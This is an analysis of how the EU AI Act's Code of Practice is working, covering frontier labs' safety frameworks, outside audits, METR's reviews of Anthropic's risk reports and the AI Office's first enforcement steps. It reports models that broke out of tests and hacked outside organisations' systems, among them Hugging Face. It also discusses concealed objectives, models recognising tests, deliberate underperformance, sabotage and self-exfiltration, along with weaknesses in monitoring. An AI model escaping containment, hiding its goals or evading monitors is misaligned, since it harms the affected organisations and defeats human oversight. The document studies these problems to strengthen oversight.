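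The AI Act itself is another possible cause of improvement. Meta has the same legal duties as the signatories, and it may have adopted some of the Code's measures while preparing to meet them. Consistent with this, the second version of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, from 2026, contains 57 new commitments, by far the most that any company added in one revision. Meta promises to review the framework at least once a year, and the Future of Life Institute notes that it now covers loss of control and that Meta will publish a description of how its models should behave. But Meta may equally have been responding to SB 53 or catching up with competitors.

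The Code's requirement that signatories assess the risk of harmful manipulation helps to separate these causes, because SB 53 has no such requirement. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk covers only weapons, cyberattacks, serious crimes that a model commits without supervision, and models that escape control.

All three of the leading full signatories now list manipulation as a risk. Google added it in its framework of 22 September 2025, a week before California's governor signed SB 53. Anthropic's compliance framework left it out in December 2025, but Anthropic's description of that framework now includes it. OpenAI included it in May 2026. Meta, by contrast, had not evaluated its models for manipulation when the Future of Life Institute collected its evidence. The signatories' listing of manipulation is the best public sign that the Code changed something, though NVIDIA, which didn't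 sign, had also listed it by the end of 2025.

The change at OpenAI is smaller than the list of risks suggests. Its governance framework describes three tiers of capability each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation, where OpenAI writes that its approach "remains exploratory". OpenAI estimates the likelihood and severity of harm for the other three risks but not yet for manipulation. It argues that monitoring people's use of a released model works better against influence campaigns than testing the model before release.

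This argument has some merit, since an influence campaign depends on fake accounts and audiences that a test can't easily reproduce, and OpenAI has published reports on influence operations that it disrupted since 2024. But that work predates the Code. So far, the Code seems to have added only a heading in a document and a public admission that the company has not yet worked out how to measure the risk. The admission is useful because the AI Office can ask next year whether the company has found a way to do so.

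### More dangerous models

Developers may also have become more careful because their models alarmed them. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic's model Mythos found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers and wrote working attacks for them, in some cases for less than $50 a run. Anthropic restricted access to the model. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of a successor, Fable 5, within days of its public release.

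Restricting Mythos is the kind of substantive decision the Code's supporters hope for, and it fits the chapter's rules on unacceptable risk. But Anthropic had strong reasons to do so even without the Code. Criminals could have used the model to attack Anthropic's customers, and the American government was plainly paying attention. Nobody outside the company can tell whether the Code played any part in the decision.

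Signatories can also look worse because their models have become more dangerous. Suppose a company tested a fairly harmless model for three weeks in 2025 and a much more dangerous one for five weeks in 2026. A measure of effort would show improvement, but an expert might lower the company's grade if five weeks was too little for the new model. Judging the effect of a safety code requires accounting for the risk at the time, which none of the published scores does systematically.

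### A comparison that would isolate the Code's effect

Signatories may simply be more diligent than non-signatories, so comparing how much each group improved isn't enough to show the Code's effect. A better test would also compare measures specific to the Code, such as assessing manipulation and forecasting when a model will pass the next risk tier, with measures that American law also requires, such as having a safety framework and reporting incidents. Diligence alone should make signatories improve more than non-signatories on both kinds of measure, so a larger gap on the Code-specific ones would suggest that the Code matters.

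Suppose an inspector with full access scored each company's practice out of 100. These numbers are invented:

| Measures | Signatories' gain | Non-signatories' gain | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only in the Code | 30 | 10 | 20 |
| Also in American law | 20 | 10 | 10 |

The estimated effect of signing is 20 − 10, or 10 points. A simple comparison on the Code's own measures would have given 20 points, because it would have counted the companies' general diligence as an effect of the Code.

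This estimate would understate how much the Code achieved if Meta uses the Code as a benchmark for its gap analysis, because Meta's score on the Code's measures would then rise too. The estimate would still correctly measure the effect of signing, which is what matters for deciding whether the legal benefits are worth offering. There are only about five leading developers to compare outside China, so one unusual company, such as xAI, could change the result.

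xAI offers a test of its own because it signed only one chapter. If signing matters, its safety work should have improved more than its transparency and its handling of copyright. On the public evidence its safety work got worse, which counts against the idea that a signature by itself improves a reluctant company. A late signature or a withdrawal would be informative as well. If Meta signed in 2027, for example, one could compare its tests on the last model before signing with those on the next one.

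The inspector would need to look at conduct, such as how many days developers tested each model, how many staff could access its parameters, and how often a safety team delayed a release. Public documents rarely contain such facts. The AI Office can obtain them from every developer and could publish averages without naming companies, although with so few companies it would have to take care that readers couldn't link the figures to particular ones.

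Evidence collection for the index ended in June 2026, and the latest frameworks in Zhu's comparison date from that summer or earlier. Neither source can therefore show how companies have behaved since the AI Office's enforcement powers began that August.

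## Can outsiders check what a signatory reports?

Nearly all the public evidence about signatories' safety work comes from documents the companies wrote about themselves. Outsiders can check some claims in these documents more fully than others. Suppose the developer of the hacking model tells the AI Office that it has a safety framework, that it tested the model for 20 business days as the framework requires, and that criminals could not use the model to shut down a power grid.

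The Office can confirm that the framework exists by reading it. It can confirm the 20 days only with the test logs or by talking to the people who ran the tests. Even complete logs could not confirm the claim about the power grid, because it is a prediction about what other people will manage to do with the model. A developer could also ignore an excellent framework, or follow it and still release a dangerous model.

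One of Anthropic's written safeguards was partly missing in practice. The company runs classifiers, automatic filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon, and first released models with them in May 2025. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the filters did not run on contractors' conversations until April 2026. Anthropic did not notice the gap for eleven months, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the personal blog ai.rud.is. Nobody could have found the gap by reading the company's safety documents, but someone comparing the filters' logs with the list of all conversations might have found it in a day.

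### What the Code gives outside evaluators

The Code requires independent evaluators to test the model, with a few exceptions, but the person who tells the board whether the company manages risk adequately can be its own head of internal audit. A signatory can therefore satisfy the chapter without any outsider, apart from the AI Office, checking whether it followed its framework.

Outside tests can also fail to establish how capable a model is. In June 2026 METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 before its release, using the same kind of remote access that customers have. It ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model METR had tried had solved. METR could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities because it had too few tasks that were hard enough. It still judged, relying partly on a small amount of extra information from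 Anthropic, that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks.

The Commission plans, in paragraph 114 of its guidelines, to make allowances for the immature market in outside evaluators. This is reasonable in the short term, because a strict rule would push developers to use whoever was available. But evaluators will hire and train staff only if they expect customers, and developers have less reason to use evaluators if they can cite a shortage. The allowance could therefore prolong the shortage unless the AI Office makes it harder to claim each year, for instance by asking developers which evaluators they approached, when, and on what terms.

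### A proposal to audit the company

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose something closer to a financial audit. Auditors would have "deep, secure access to non-public information" to verify developers' safety and security claims and judge their practices against relevant standards. They would examine the whole company, including how it makes safety decisions, protects its models from theft and uses models it has not released. At the developer of the hacking model, auditors could read the test logs, see how much computing power the testers received, and ask staff whether anyone had objected to the release.

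The proposal defines four AI Assurance Levels, which grade audits by how much the auditors have to take on trust. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1, which they describe as the peak of current practice, as the baseline for all frontier developers. Auditors at this level rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At level 2, the near-term goal for the most advanced developers, auditors see more non-public information, depend less on the company's statements and assess risks across the whole company. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible, and only at level 4 could auditors rule out that the company had deceived them about something important.

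A level 2 audit would probably catch most of the box-ticking that the Code allows, such as a chief risk officer without staff or a 20-day test that ended after eight days. It might miss a company that lied carefully, but the AI Office can seek a fine for misleading answers, and a company that only wants to save effort has little reason to risk an elaborate fraud.

Signatories normally have to update their model reports under the Code every six months, but Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They would attach conditions to each finding, so that it lapses when a condition no longer holds. For example, a finding that the hacking model is safe might assume that only vetted customers can use it, and would lapse if the developer opened it to everyone.

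The proposal's rules on independence address the weakness behind TRUSTe's skipped reviews. Auditors would disclose their financial relationships, use standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. A non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the American board that oversees accounting firms, could revoke their accreditation. But the proposal leaves open who should pay, and only calls for urgent work on alternatives to payment by the audited company. Several of its co-authors work for organisations that already evaluate AI developers and would probably gain work from it, which is a reason to be a little wary of their confidence that the market can grow quickly without losing quality.

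Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks people are discussing audits that the science can't yet support, at least for the risk that humans lose control of AI. Companies don't make standardised claims that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute, and nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. A company can report good results on alignment tests, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training merely taught the model to do well on those tests.

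This is a serious objection to auditing the claim that a model is safe, but a much weaker one to auditing procedures. An auditor can check whether a filter ran on every conversation, or whether a test lasted as long as the company reported, without a theory of loss of control. Since the Code consists largely of procedures, audits could start there.

### Why tests cannot prove that something is absent

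Even an honest and skilful tester may be unable to support the most serious safety claims. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that governments increasingly want evidence that a model has no hidden objectives, while testers mostly observe what the model does. No amount of such testing can distinguish a model that conceals an objective during a test from one that never had one, because both leave the same record.

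They call a safety claim *fragile* if an independent party cannot reproduce the check under comparable conditions, or if the evidence is of the wrong kind to support the claim. A fragile claim may still be true. They think ordinary tests are enough to measure bias or to show that a model *has* a capability. For example, if the hacking model breaks into a practice server, it can hack. It is harder to use such tests to show that something is missing, such as a capability.

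They also compared the access that laws seem to assume with the access independent checkers can actually get. They judged that outsiders with carefully arranged access to the model could partly verify the evidence accepted under Article 55 of the AI Act. They rated California's SB 53 lower because checking its claims about catastrophic risk would require deeper access than any independent checker routinely has.

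Seth and Sankarapu propose that the law limit how much weight behavioural tests can carry, and that outside testers get evidence from inside the model. One technique is a *linear probe*, a simple program trained to recognise a pattern in a model's internal activity. In one experiment they cite, probes caught 95–99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. They acknowledge that such methods are not mature enough to close the gap alone.

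False alarms are part of the difficulty. Suppose a model gives 100,000 answers, of which 100 are deceptive. A probe that catches 95% of the deceptive answers and wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones would flag 95 deceptive answers and 999 honest ones, so only about 9% of its alarms would be real. An auditor could use the probe to choose which answers to investigate, but not to declare the model honest or dishonest.

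The best reply to Seth and Sankarapu is that the AI Act requires developers to assess and reduce risks, not to provide proof. The Code calls for an estimate of how likely harm is, and behavioural tests can inform that estimate if they catch some of the dangerous models. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous hidden objective, and that the tests never raise a false alarm. If the tests would expose half of such models, a pass lowers the chance to about 5% (0.05 ÷ 0.95), and if they would expose 90%, a pass lowers it to about 1%.

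Seth and Sankarapu describe the case where the tests expose no models with hidden objectives, so passing them leaves the chance that a model has one at 10%. The disagreement is therefore about how often such a model would recognise a test and behave well throughout. Nobody knows this rate, and it probably rises as models become more capable. A developer that reports a low chance of a hidden objective should have to state and justify the detection rate it assumed.

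Developers can also argue that a model is safe because it is too weak to do much damage, whatever its aims. Tests support this argument better, although a model might deliberately underperform. METR's experience with Mythos 5 also suggests that testers are running out of tasks hard enough to find a model's limits.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic relied on both kinds of argument in its *Risk Report* of 14 August 2026, which it published under its own voluntary policy, not under the Code. The 186-page report covers the period up to 15 July. It rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models in high-stakes settings as low, up from "very low" in February. Anthropic bases this rating on eight claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that undetected severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere is very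 unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm. The company also lists ways it might be wrong, such as models recognising tests more often than it believes.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined this argument for METR. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part of the review but did neither. METR made changes after Anthropic's feedback, but the conclusions stayed the same.

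The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, not on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

These judgements are compatible. A bank with a broken alarm may be safe tonight because no burglar in town can open its vault, but its managers would have no warning when a better burglar arrived. Similarly, a review that rests on a model's limited capabilities is reassuring only until the company builds a stronger model.

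The reviewers saw examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, and some of these led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. Even a careful reader of the public report would therefore have thought too well of the monitoring. There can be a good reason for such omissions, because a list of gaps in a company's monitoring would help anyone who wanted to evade it. But a company could give the same reason to hide carelessness, so somebody independent has to see the full text and be free to tell the public how much the missing parts matter.

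METR (2026) had reached a similar verdict when it reviewed the part of Anthropic's February report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 or an older model could automate research. The report relied partly on a survey about how the model was used inside the company, and METR found the sample too small and the questions too coarse to reveal much. Anthropic's summary had also counted one missing answer as a "no". Evidence that appeared later, including METR's own tests, led it to agree with the report that the risk was very low. It would probably have rejected that conclusion if it had only had the report.

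METR got much more access in the autumn. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving six METR staff nearly the same access to its internal tools and systems as its own risk assessment team has, along with company hardware and office space (春夏冬, 2026). The article's headline, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, adds that Anthropic has no veto over publication of the risk analysis.

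Greater access did not make the evidence public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other AI developers speed up. METR could still disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it listed the important evidence it could not discuss.

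On the same day, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July had been low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

| METR's review | What METR saw | Its view of the risk | Its main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated research, May 2026 | The February report and other non-public material | Very low, as Anthropic concluded | A weak survey, wrongly summarised |
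| Misalignment, October 2026 | The internal version of the August report | Low, as a best guess | The report could not confidently rule out misalignment |
| Automated research, November 2026 | A private version of the August report and extensive internal data | Low | The models may have crossed a warning threshold |

METR agreed with Anthropic's overall rating every time, but each time it also published serious criticism and explained the basis for its agreement. A reviewer that was going easy on Anthropic would probably have avoided doing this, though leniency remains possible because METR needs the company's cooperation.

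The reviews are also evidence that preparing for an outside check can help a company find incidents it had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models had broken into real computer systems during security tests, and found three. In August, while assembling transcripts that METR had asked to see, Anthropic noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth case, from January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

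All this depended on Anthropic's consent, and the terms changed from one review to the next. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covered an earlier report, drew on an unredacted version and other materials, while the October reviewers had only the report. Signing the Code also has little to do with whether a company consents. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment of AI agents working inside companies. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI took part, but so did Meta, which has not signed. The AI Office doesn't need consent, since it can demand the access that a developer's own employees have. It could ask for the evidence that Anthropic withheld from the public, and a company could hardly object that this would help its competitors.

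### Models that only the company uses

Outsiders have the least chance of checking an unreleased model. Anthropic disclosed in its August report that it had such a model, called Model 2, which it did not plan to release. According to Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Anthropic also used Mythos Preview internally for at least six weeks before its public announcement in April 2026.

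A company's most capable models are often internal, and they may work with its training systems, security controls and safety tests. A misaligned model could sabotage the training of its successor, and a dishonest employee could steal a model or use a version without safety filters. If companies hand more of their research to internal models, they will have more reason to keep the best ones from competitors.

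Delaney and colleagues point out that the AI Act doesn't specify whether it covers purely internal use. The Code goes further by defining "use" to include use by the signatory. Signatories must consider a model's ability to automate AI research and must protect against models that try to copy themselves out or commit sabotage. The model report must also describe how the developer has used the model to build, oversee or evaluate other models.

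But the developer sends that report by the day of release. A company that never releases a model could argue that it owes no report on it, even if the model helps build every product it sells. The AI Office would then learn about the model mainly from the reports on those products, or by asking. California and New York laws cover internal use more clearly. They require developers to describe their plans for managing its risks and to report on those risks every three months or on another reasonable schedule, although neither state sets a minimum standard for the plans.

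Delaney and colleagues suggest that developers write a report whenever they start using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. The report would give evidence of means, motive and opportunity, as in a criminal investigation. Means would be the model's scores on software and research tests, motive would be any misbehaviour in tests that tempt it, and opportunity would be its permissions and how well the company monitors it. The report would go to the regulator, with defences against dishonest employees in a confidential annex because publishing them would help the people they are meant to stop.

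Evidence of opportunity is the easiest to check, since an inspector can compare a list of permissions with the company's systems. Evidence of motive is harder to check because a model might recognise the temptation as a test, a problem Seth and Sankarapu describe. Regulators could therefore get the most from internal-use reports by concentrating on what a model can access.

Companies may resist firm commitments on how they use their models internally. The AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin has criticised Anthropic because its Frontier Compliance Framework, written for legal purposes, contains no binding provisions on internal use. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints the criticism and reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the framework as necessary for flexibility. Companies do need some freedom in how they use experimental models, but without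 any fixed commitment, an auditor who found a powerful model running unmonitored could judge this only against the Act's general duty to reduce risks.

### The letter to EU leaders

In November 2026 three non-profits, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, wrote to the European Council, where the leaders of the member states meet. Two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell joined them. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, they called for full enforcement of the Act and the Code, and argued that the most demanding duties rest on developers' self-declarations, so the EU should build the capacity to verify claims such as how much computing power a developer used and how its models scored in evaluations.

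The description is fair for most of what signatories file. It is less true of what the AI Office could do, since the Office already has the legal power to investigate a declaration. The Office may lack enough people and equipment to use that power routinely. The letter's two examples are well chosen because both concern facts that an inspector can check without having to prove a model safe, which is harder.

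The computing power used to train a model helps determine whether it belongs in the systemic-risk class. A declared figure of 9 × 10^24 operations falls just below the threshold, and an inspector could check it against records of which chips ran and for how long.

An inspector can also check evaluation results by rerunning only a sample of the tests. Suppose a developer reports 50 results and misstates ten. An inspector who reruns five tests chosen at random has a 69% chance of picking at least one misstated result, and rerunning ten raises the chance to 92%. The developer can't know in advance which tests the inspector will choose, so it has a reason to report all 50 results honestly. But the results could all pass this check even if the tests were too easy to reveal what the model can do.

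## What has the regulator done about shortfalls?

By early December 2026, four months after gaining its enforcement powers, the AI Office had asked developers many questions but had not publicly penalised any of them. The only one of these powers it had visibly used was the request for information, a formal demand for documents or answers under the AI Act. The most revealing case, involving OpenAI and Anthropic, shows how the regulator treats companies that sign the Code and then have a serious failure.

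### A year of talks

During the Code's first year, the Office supervised developers mainly by talking to them. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, calls its approach that year very cooperative. His firm represents model developers in the EU, so he saw this firsthand.

The talks went better with some signatories than with others. In May 2026 Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that OpenAI was "proactively offering to give access", while talks with Anthropic had not reached a stage where he could speculate about access, according to a Reuters story on KFGO's website. By June Anthropic had offered its Mythos model to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Euronews reported in September that the EU had access, in *The EU got access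 to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026).

Signing had not obliged either company to open its models whenever the regulator asked. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, pointed out in June that access would become mandatory only in August. The timing suggests that the new legal power did more than the signature to get the regulator access, although Anthropic may just have needed the summer to arrange it securely.

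Signatories also met the Office at the fourth meeting of the Signatory Taskforce on 17 July 2026. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026), the Office explained that developers can analyse how people use a released model as part of the monitoring that Measure 3.5 requires. Information about a model's use and behaviour complements pre-release tests and helps at several stages of risk assessment. The Office added that a developer invoking a marginal-risk clause would need evidence and a proper procedure. It also went through the copyright duty to publish information about the web crawlers that collect training data and to notify rightsholders automatically when this information changes.

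Such explanations help signatories that want to follow the Code and make it harder for reluctant ones to claim that a measure was unclear, but they don't show whether anyone was falling short. Neither Uuk's summary nor CADE's mentions a signatory that the Office criticised or a framework that changed as a result. The safety discussion was mostly about models already available to customers, whereas the incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that month happened during tests.

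### The first requests for information

The Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began. Each was titled "Simple request for information", a title Mätzler thought misleading. He inferred from the questions that the Office expects developers to have checked which of the Act's classes their models belong to, drafted their documentation and appointed a representative. It also expects them to have signed the Code or to comply with its three chapters another way. Developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties under Article 55.

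More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received information requests from the EU, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). The European Commission lists only 22 companies that have signed any part of the Code, so at least nine recipients had probably not signed. Signing the Code did not exempt developers from scrutiny either.

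On 9 October, Virkkunen told the Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts who advise on enforcing the Act, that the requests covered security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). Under security, the Office asked whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. These are good questions for learning about conduct, because a company can't answer them fully by sending its safety policy. But the answers are still the companies' own accounts, and the Office has not announced any inspection to check them.

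According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), Virkkunen said some developers received no request because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them in recent months. This is the closest thing so far to the lighter scrutiny that the Commission's guidelines offer signatories, but non-signatories can also have such dialogue. The Commission didn't name the recipients, so outsiders can't check whether the companies it left out had signed the code.

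The Office has also opened separate tools for complaints and whistleblowers, and a channel for companies that build products on other developers' models. For a small regulator, these may matter as much as the requests. An employee who knows that a 20-day test stopped after eight days can report it in an afternoon, while an official might need weeks to find out. In the cost model described earlier, such reports would raise the chance of detection without new inspectors.

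### Thirty-six people

*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the powers began. Virkkunen's figures from June were over 40 people in the AI safety unit and more than 140 in the whole Office. The counts of 36 and over 40 may describe the same unit at different times.

Either number is small for the job. With more than 30 companies answering the August requests, the unit has about one person per company. The evaluator METR has six people with access to Anthropic's internal systems. If the Office assigned six people to each of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, xAI and Meta, it would have six of its 36 evaluators left for all other developers.

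The Commission is trying to make up for its shortfalls with outside help, including the Scientific Panel and a pool of specialised AI safety firms (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*). It has also appointed a lead scientific adviser for testing. But by October it was facing criticism in Europe over the pace and resources of its enforcement, according to Uuk (2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). Hungary has proposed putting EU safety teams inside the leading developers, which would give the Office a much better view of their work but require far more people.

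More access might not be enough. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’*, argues that developers still decide what "safe" means, which evaluation counts as conclusive and when to stop testing, and that the law doesn't require them to disclose these as decisions. She proposes a public taxonomy of such choices, which would show what each developer decided without dictating the decision. A developer that ended its tests after eight days would have to record this as a choice. This would help a short-staffed regulator, since officials can compare 30 companies' answers much faster if they all use the same headings.

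A small staff also has to choose which risks to pursue. The Commission's announcement, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, lists threats to fundamental rights alongside cyberattacks and loss of control. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, warned the Commission not to spend its resources only on cyberattacks and loss of control, and said that enforcement "should not be headline-driven". The August requests were broader than she feared, because they also covered copyright and training. But the only matter known to be moving towards an investigation is about hacking by models that escaped their tests, and that hacking had been in the headlines all summer.

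### Two signatories under investigation

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had entered outside organisations' computer systems during tests. Commission officials told reporters on 31 July that both companies had informed them privately before the news became public. The officials left open whether they would follow up more formally, according to Foo in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

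The companies then gave the Office documents voluntarily. The Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests, Euronews reported on 14 October in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The Scientific Panel contributed questions after its special meeting with Virkkunen. The companies had to say in which cases their models had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what they had since changed in their risk assessment, safety and security practices, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. Uuk noted that by late November the Commission also wanted to know about reports that the newest models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

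Asking about *all* cases was sensible, because Anthropic's first search had missed an incident that the company found only while preparing transcripts for METR. A careless answer to the Commission carries a greater risk, because the Office can seek a fine for a misleading answer even if it can't penalise the incident. This pressure comes from the Act, so it would apply equally to a company that had never signed the Code.

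On 4 December Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could open that month or slip to January. The Commission's spokesperson would say only that it had sent requests and was "currently assessing the replies" (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). More than four months had passed since the companies disclosed the incidents. The Commission had not yet opened proceedings, so a fine was still some way off. The November letter to EU leaders asked the Commission to follow its requests by using its other powers as necessary, from testing the models itself to removing them from the market.

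### Does the research exemption cover testing?

The Commission's power to penalise either company may depend on an exemption in the Act. Article 2(8) excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before the developer places it on the market, except testing in real-world conditions. According to Constantin, lawyers argued in October that the exemption covers the two companies' tests. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

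The lawyers' reading of the exemption is the plainer one, because the exemption names testing. It is also sensible policy, since developers have to test dangerous abilities somewhere, and if the regulator punished every laboratory accident, companies might run fewer of the tests that the Code is meant to encourage.

The Commission's best argument comes from Article 55, which requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's development as well as its release and use. If the exemption removed everything that happens before release, it is hard to see which development risks this duty would still cover. The lawyers could reply that the duty starts only when a model reaches the market, and that it concerns flaws that development leaves in the released model rather than accidents during development.

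Both sides may also have to argue about facts. Stan describes one of the OpenAI models as the company's flagship. If customers were already using it, OpenAI would struggle to rely on an exemption for work done before release. The exemption has an exception for testing in real-world conditions, but it probably doesn't apply here, even though the models reached real companies' computers. The Act defines such testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, which hardly describes an escape.

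Suppose the hacking model's developer runs it in a badly sealed test network, and the model gets out and breaks into a hospital's computers. The table shows what could follow under three interpretations of the exemption.

| Interpretation | Can the Commission fine the developer? | What are the Code's promises about safe testing worth? |
|---|---|---|
| The Act covers nothing that happens before release | No | They are purely voluntary |
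| The Act exempts the test but not the duty to assess risk | Yes, if the developer had not properly assessed the risk of an escape | They are the easiest way to show a proper assessment |
| The Act covers tests of any model already on the market | Yes for a released model, no for a new one | They have legal backing only for models that customers already use |

If the lawyers are right, signatories to the Code have promised more than the law requires. They have agreed to protect their models against insiders, including the models themselves, and to consider the risk that humans lose control. But a signatory that secured its test network carelessly would lose only some of the regulator's trust. Legal certainty would then have little value for this part of the Code, because developers would have no legal uncertainty to resolve. A developer might also refuse to answer questions about its tests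 on the ground that the Commission doesn't need the answers to enforce the Act.

The exemption would also cover the most dangerous period, before release. Developers test a new model's hacking abilities then, often without the safeguards customers will get, and the model may be more capable than anything already on sale. An exemption that ends on release day would protect the developer when it knows least about the model. I find it hard to believe lawmakers wanted that result for the top class of models, but courts may still read the law that way.

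The same uncertainty affects incident reports. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that OpenAI had to report its incident, in which an agent hacked the AI company Hugging Face, but that developers may not have to report similar incidents in future. Signatories could then be the only developers committed to reporting them. This would be an advantage of the Code, provided that signatories kept reporting incidents when the law did not require it.

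Effects in the EU matter here too, because Article 55 concerns systemic risks "at Union level". The signers of the November letter believe the models attacked European computer systems. If the replies show that every victim was outside Europe, the two companies will have another argument against the Commission's involvement.

### Did the signature make any difference?

The evidence on disclosure slightly favours the Code. Both signatories told the Commission before they told the public, which is how an arrangement based on trust should work. But the officials didn't say how far in advance, and the companies had other reasons to disclose. The Act requires every developer in its top class to report serious incidents, and the victim in OpenAI's case was a well-known company that might have published the story anyway.

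Meta, which has not signed, provides the most useful comparison. Borak lists its models, along with OpenAI's and Anthropic's, in the hacking incidents that preceded the first requests. There is no public account of whether Meta also informed the Commission in advance. If it did, signing probably made no difference to disclosure.

The Commission has not been visibly more lenient with companies that signed the code. It formally questioned two full signatories, found their voluntary documents inadequate and may soon investigate them, while no report has named Meta, which did not sign, as the target of an investigation. This doesn't show that the Commission treats signatories more harshly, because it may have questioned Meta without announcing it, or Meta's incident may have been less serious.

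Another possible explanation is that the signatories' fuller disclosures gave the Commission more to ask about. If so, the next developer will have a reason to disclose less. The US Environmental Protection Agency's Audit Policy reduces this problem by stating in advance how much it will cut penalties for companies that disclose violations, which the EU's guidelines do not do. If this case ends in a fine, the Commission could state how much it reduced the fine for early disclosure, so that other companies can plan around that figure.

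The Commission may also move slowly for reasons unrelated to the Code. Both companies are American, and Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, told Bertuzzi that the US administration might treat enforcement as an attack on American commercial interests. A delay or a small fine would so be weak evidence that signing had led to milder treatment. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) mentions a Hugging Face lawsuit among the matters facing OpenAI, and signing the Code gives no protection against that lawsuit.

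Supporters of the bargain can argue that it worked roughly as intended. The Commission learned of the incidents from the companies rather than the press. It already had channels to both companies, asked them for documents, found the documents inadequate and moved to formal powers within about three months. Signatories must also file their safety frameworks with the Office, so it can compare their answers with their commitments. The ability to make that comparison is the advantage most clearly due to the Code, since most of the others would exist under the Act alone. The Office hasn't shown that it has made the comparison.

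Critics can answer that the bargain was supposed to prevent such incidents. Anthropic and OpenAI had the two highest-rated safety frameworks before the Code existed, and they had been signed up to it for about a year. Yet both ran tests from which models could reach other organisations' computers, and Anthropic did not notice its cases until it looked for them. This is what one would expect if the Code had produced good documents but had not changed the test environments.

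The critics' argument is strong against the Code's first year but weaker against the enforced version, because these incidents happened before 2 August 2026, when the Commission could first impose fines. The timing also complicates the case, because the Commission would probably have to show that a failing, such as a poor assessment of the risk of escape, continued into August.

The companies' answers about what they changed, and when, are therefore the most informative evidence in the case. If they rebuilt their test environments within days of discovering the incidents, embarrassment was probably the cause. Changes made after the formal requests arrived would suggest that the regulator prompted them. Changes that closely follow the Code's security measures would at least suggest that signing helped the companies decide what to do. The Commission has these answers but has not published them.
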